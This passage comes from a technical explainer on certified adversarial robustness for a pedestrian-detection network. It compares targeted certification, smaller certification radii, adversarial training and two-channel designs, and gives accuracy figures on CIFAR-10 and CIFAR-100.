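| Protected confusion | Clean accuracy | No proof, general training | No proof, targeted training |
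|---|---|---|---|
| Every confusion | 68.2% | – | – |
| Frog as bird | 72.1% | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Dog as anything else | 69.3% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Anything else as ship | 75.2% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Any animal as any vehicle | 73.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% |

In each case, the chosen guarantee became stronger and clean accuracy rose by between 1 and 7 points. The guarantee against mistaking a frog for a bird is the closest match to one against mistaking a pedestrian for background, because each protects one class from one particular mistake. Protecting a pedestrian from every confusion would be more like the dog example, where clean accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

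These gains are relative to a network certified against every confusion, so targeted certification may still reduce accuracy compared with ordinary training. The experiments also used small networks and an early certified training method. CC-Dist, which is designed to rule out every confusion, now has higher clean accuracy than any network in the table. Combining it with a cost matrix might help further, but that would need testing. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* applies the same kind of cost matrix to smoothed classifiers, which can be much larger.

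Protecting only pedestrians could even reduce misses. In the earlier two-cloud model, with 19 background examples for every pedestrian, standard training missed 10% of pedestrians and robust training missed 30%. If training defends pedestrians against the attack but treats background as unaltered, the cut-off moves from 0.74 under standard training to 0.48, further from the pedestrians. The miss rate falls to about 6%, while the false alarm rate roughly doubles, from 0.3% to 0.7% of background examples. A real detector would probably benefit less, because this simple model leaves out the useful features that robust training may suppress.

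### Choosing a smaller radius

The simplest compromise is to certify against smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, lowering the limit from 8/255 to 2/255 raises CC-Dist's clean accuracy by about 26 points. Its certified accuracy also rises, but each certificate covers a much smaller range of changes.

In the earlier coat example, the interval bound required the coat and the road to differ in brightness by more than four times the radius, which is 32 steps at 8/255 and 8 steps at 2/255. This suggests that reducing the radius from 8/255 to 2/255 would remove the pressure to weaken that feature for people whose coats differ from the road by between 8 and 32 steps.

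By certifying at 2/255 instead of 8/255, the carmaker gives up any guarantee against changes of 3 to 8 steps. A certificate at 8/255 also holds at 2/255, but the reverse isn't true. The smaller set of covered changes also excludes more sensor noise and haze. A smaller radius lowers the extra error $D$ in the break-even rule, but it also lowers the share of encounters $q$ that the guarantee covers.

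A carmaker can sensibly base the certified radius on a specific hazard, such as the noise measured on the actual camera, and certify only as far as that hazard requires. It can still train the network with a larger radius. It can also verify the finished network at several radii and publish the share of people whose detection is certified at each.

Another option is to keep the radius and accept fewer certificates. SABR and MTL-IBP can produce networks with high clean accuracy and few certificates if their settings are close to ordinary adversarial training. Kaulen and colleagues deliberately excluded such settings from their search, so their results don't show whether a single network could match the 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy of the 2021 composite. A carmaker most concerned about missed pedestrians would want to search those settings.

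### Comparison with adversarial training and testing

The main alternative is to train the detector adversarially and test it with strong attacks, without proving that it is robust. The table compares this approach with the five designs. The clean accuracy given for adversarial training is that of De Palma's adversarially trained teacher network.

| Design | What is proved | Effect on clean accuracy | Main weakness |
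|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and testing | Almost nothing | 88.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | An untried attack may succeed |
| Selector | Answers on images that provably stay with the certified network | 90.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Keeps confident misses |
| Mixture | Answers where the robust network keeps a wide lead | Up 7.86 points on CIFAR-100, without proof | Loses certificates with narrow leads |
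| Second channel, either may brake | Every detection certified in that channel | Not measured, but no more misses than the main detector | More false alarms |
| Chosen confusions | Only the chosen confusions don't occur | Up 1 to 7 points over general certification | Tested on small, older networks |
| Smaller radius | Answers under smaller changes | 81.6% at 2/255, 55.2% at 8/255 | Larger changes are unprotected |

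A carmaker can combine several of these designs with adversarial training, for example by adversarially training the core network in a selector or the main detector in a two-channel system. That network would then have measured robustness where no certificate applies. Adversarial training can also use techniques from certified training, even when the goal is not a proof. De Palma and colleagues tested ForwAbs, a penalty based on interval bounds that needs only one extra run of the network and can prevent catastrophic overfitting.

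The either-channel design does most to protect recall, but a fair comparison is with another design that has two networks. In the invented example with independent errors, a main detector that misses 10 people in 100 and a certified channel that misses 20 would together miss 2. Replacing the certified channel with an uncertified one that misses 10 would reduce the total to 1. The guarantee would therefore add 1 missed pedestrian in 100, compared with 10 if the certified network replaced the main detector. However, two uncertified networks trained in similar ways may share more of their mistakes, which would narrow the difference between the two pairs or even reverse it. Researchers would have to record which pedestrians each network misses to measure this overlap, because it can't be calculated from each network's overall recall.
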